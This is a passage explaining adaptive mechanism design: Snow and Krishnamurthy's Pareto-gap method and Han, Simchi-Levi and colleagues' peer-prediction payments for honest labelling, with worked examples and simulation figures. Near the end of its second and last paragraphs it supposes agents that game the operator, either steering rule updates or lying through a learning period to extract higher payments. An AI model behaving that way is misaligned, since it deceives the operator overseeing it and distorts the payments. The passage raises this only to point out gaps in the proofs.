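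In Snow and Krishnamurthy's method, the operator sets the rules, observes the agents' choices and tests whether any set of utility functions could make those choices socially optimal. The test is a linear program, and the "Pareto gap" measures how far the choices are from passing. The operator then makes small random changes to the rules, moves in a direction that reduces the gap, and repeats the process. They proved that this converges to the rules with the smallest possible gap. If that gap is above zero, none of the available rules lead to a social optimum.

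The goal is Pareto optimality, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. This standard can be much weaker than maximum welfare. If the 4-car and the 2-car hold the two slots and payments are impossible, the allocation is already Pareto optimal, although welfare is 6 instead of the maximum of 17. The method also assumes that agents play an equilibrium under each version of the rules and treat each round as a separate game. An agent that understood how the operator adjusts the rules could change its behaviour to get rules that suit it better.

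In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues study an operator that pays for honest reports without knowing how reliable they are. In their example, two people label pictures as cats or tigers. Each is right 90% of the time, and looking at a picture takes effort worth 0.1. If both receive 1 when their labels agree and lose 1 when they differ, then after subtracting effort, a labeler earns 0.54 on average by working honestly, earns 0 by guessing and loses 0.74 by lying.

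A payment of 5/32, or about 0.16, would just cover the effort. If the labellers were right only 80% of the time, that would be too little, but a payment of 1 would still be enough. The operator therefore starts with generous payments and reduces them as it learns how often honest labels agree. Han and colleagues proved that this keeps honest work worthwhile with high probability, and that the total overpayment to *N* agents grows as *N*√*T*, the best possible rate. This bound is on payments, so it isn't comparable with the welfare losses of the auctions above.

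In 1,000 simulated runs of a million rounds, with three agents and three labels, no agent would ever have gained by lying or guessing. But the operator first had to check about 100,000 labels against the truth, at a cost of 3 each. The total, about 300,000, was a third of what the agents spent on effort in the whole run.

An operator could use such payments to learn whether a server was slow, since several cars can observe this, but not to learn what a slot is worth to one user, since no other agent can observe that value. The proof also assumes that agents care only about the current round. An agent that plans ahead could disagree with the others on purpose, so that the operator underestimates how often honest reports agree and pays more later. The safety margin in the payments allows for occasional lies, but the proof doesn't cover an agent that lies throughout a learning period.
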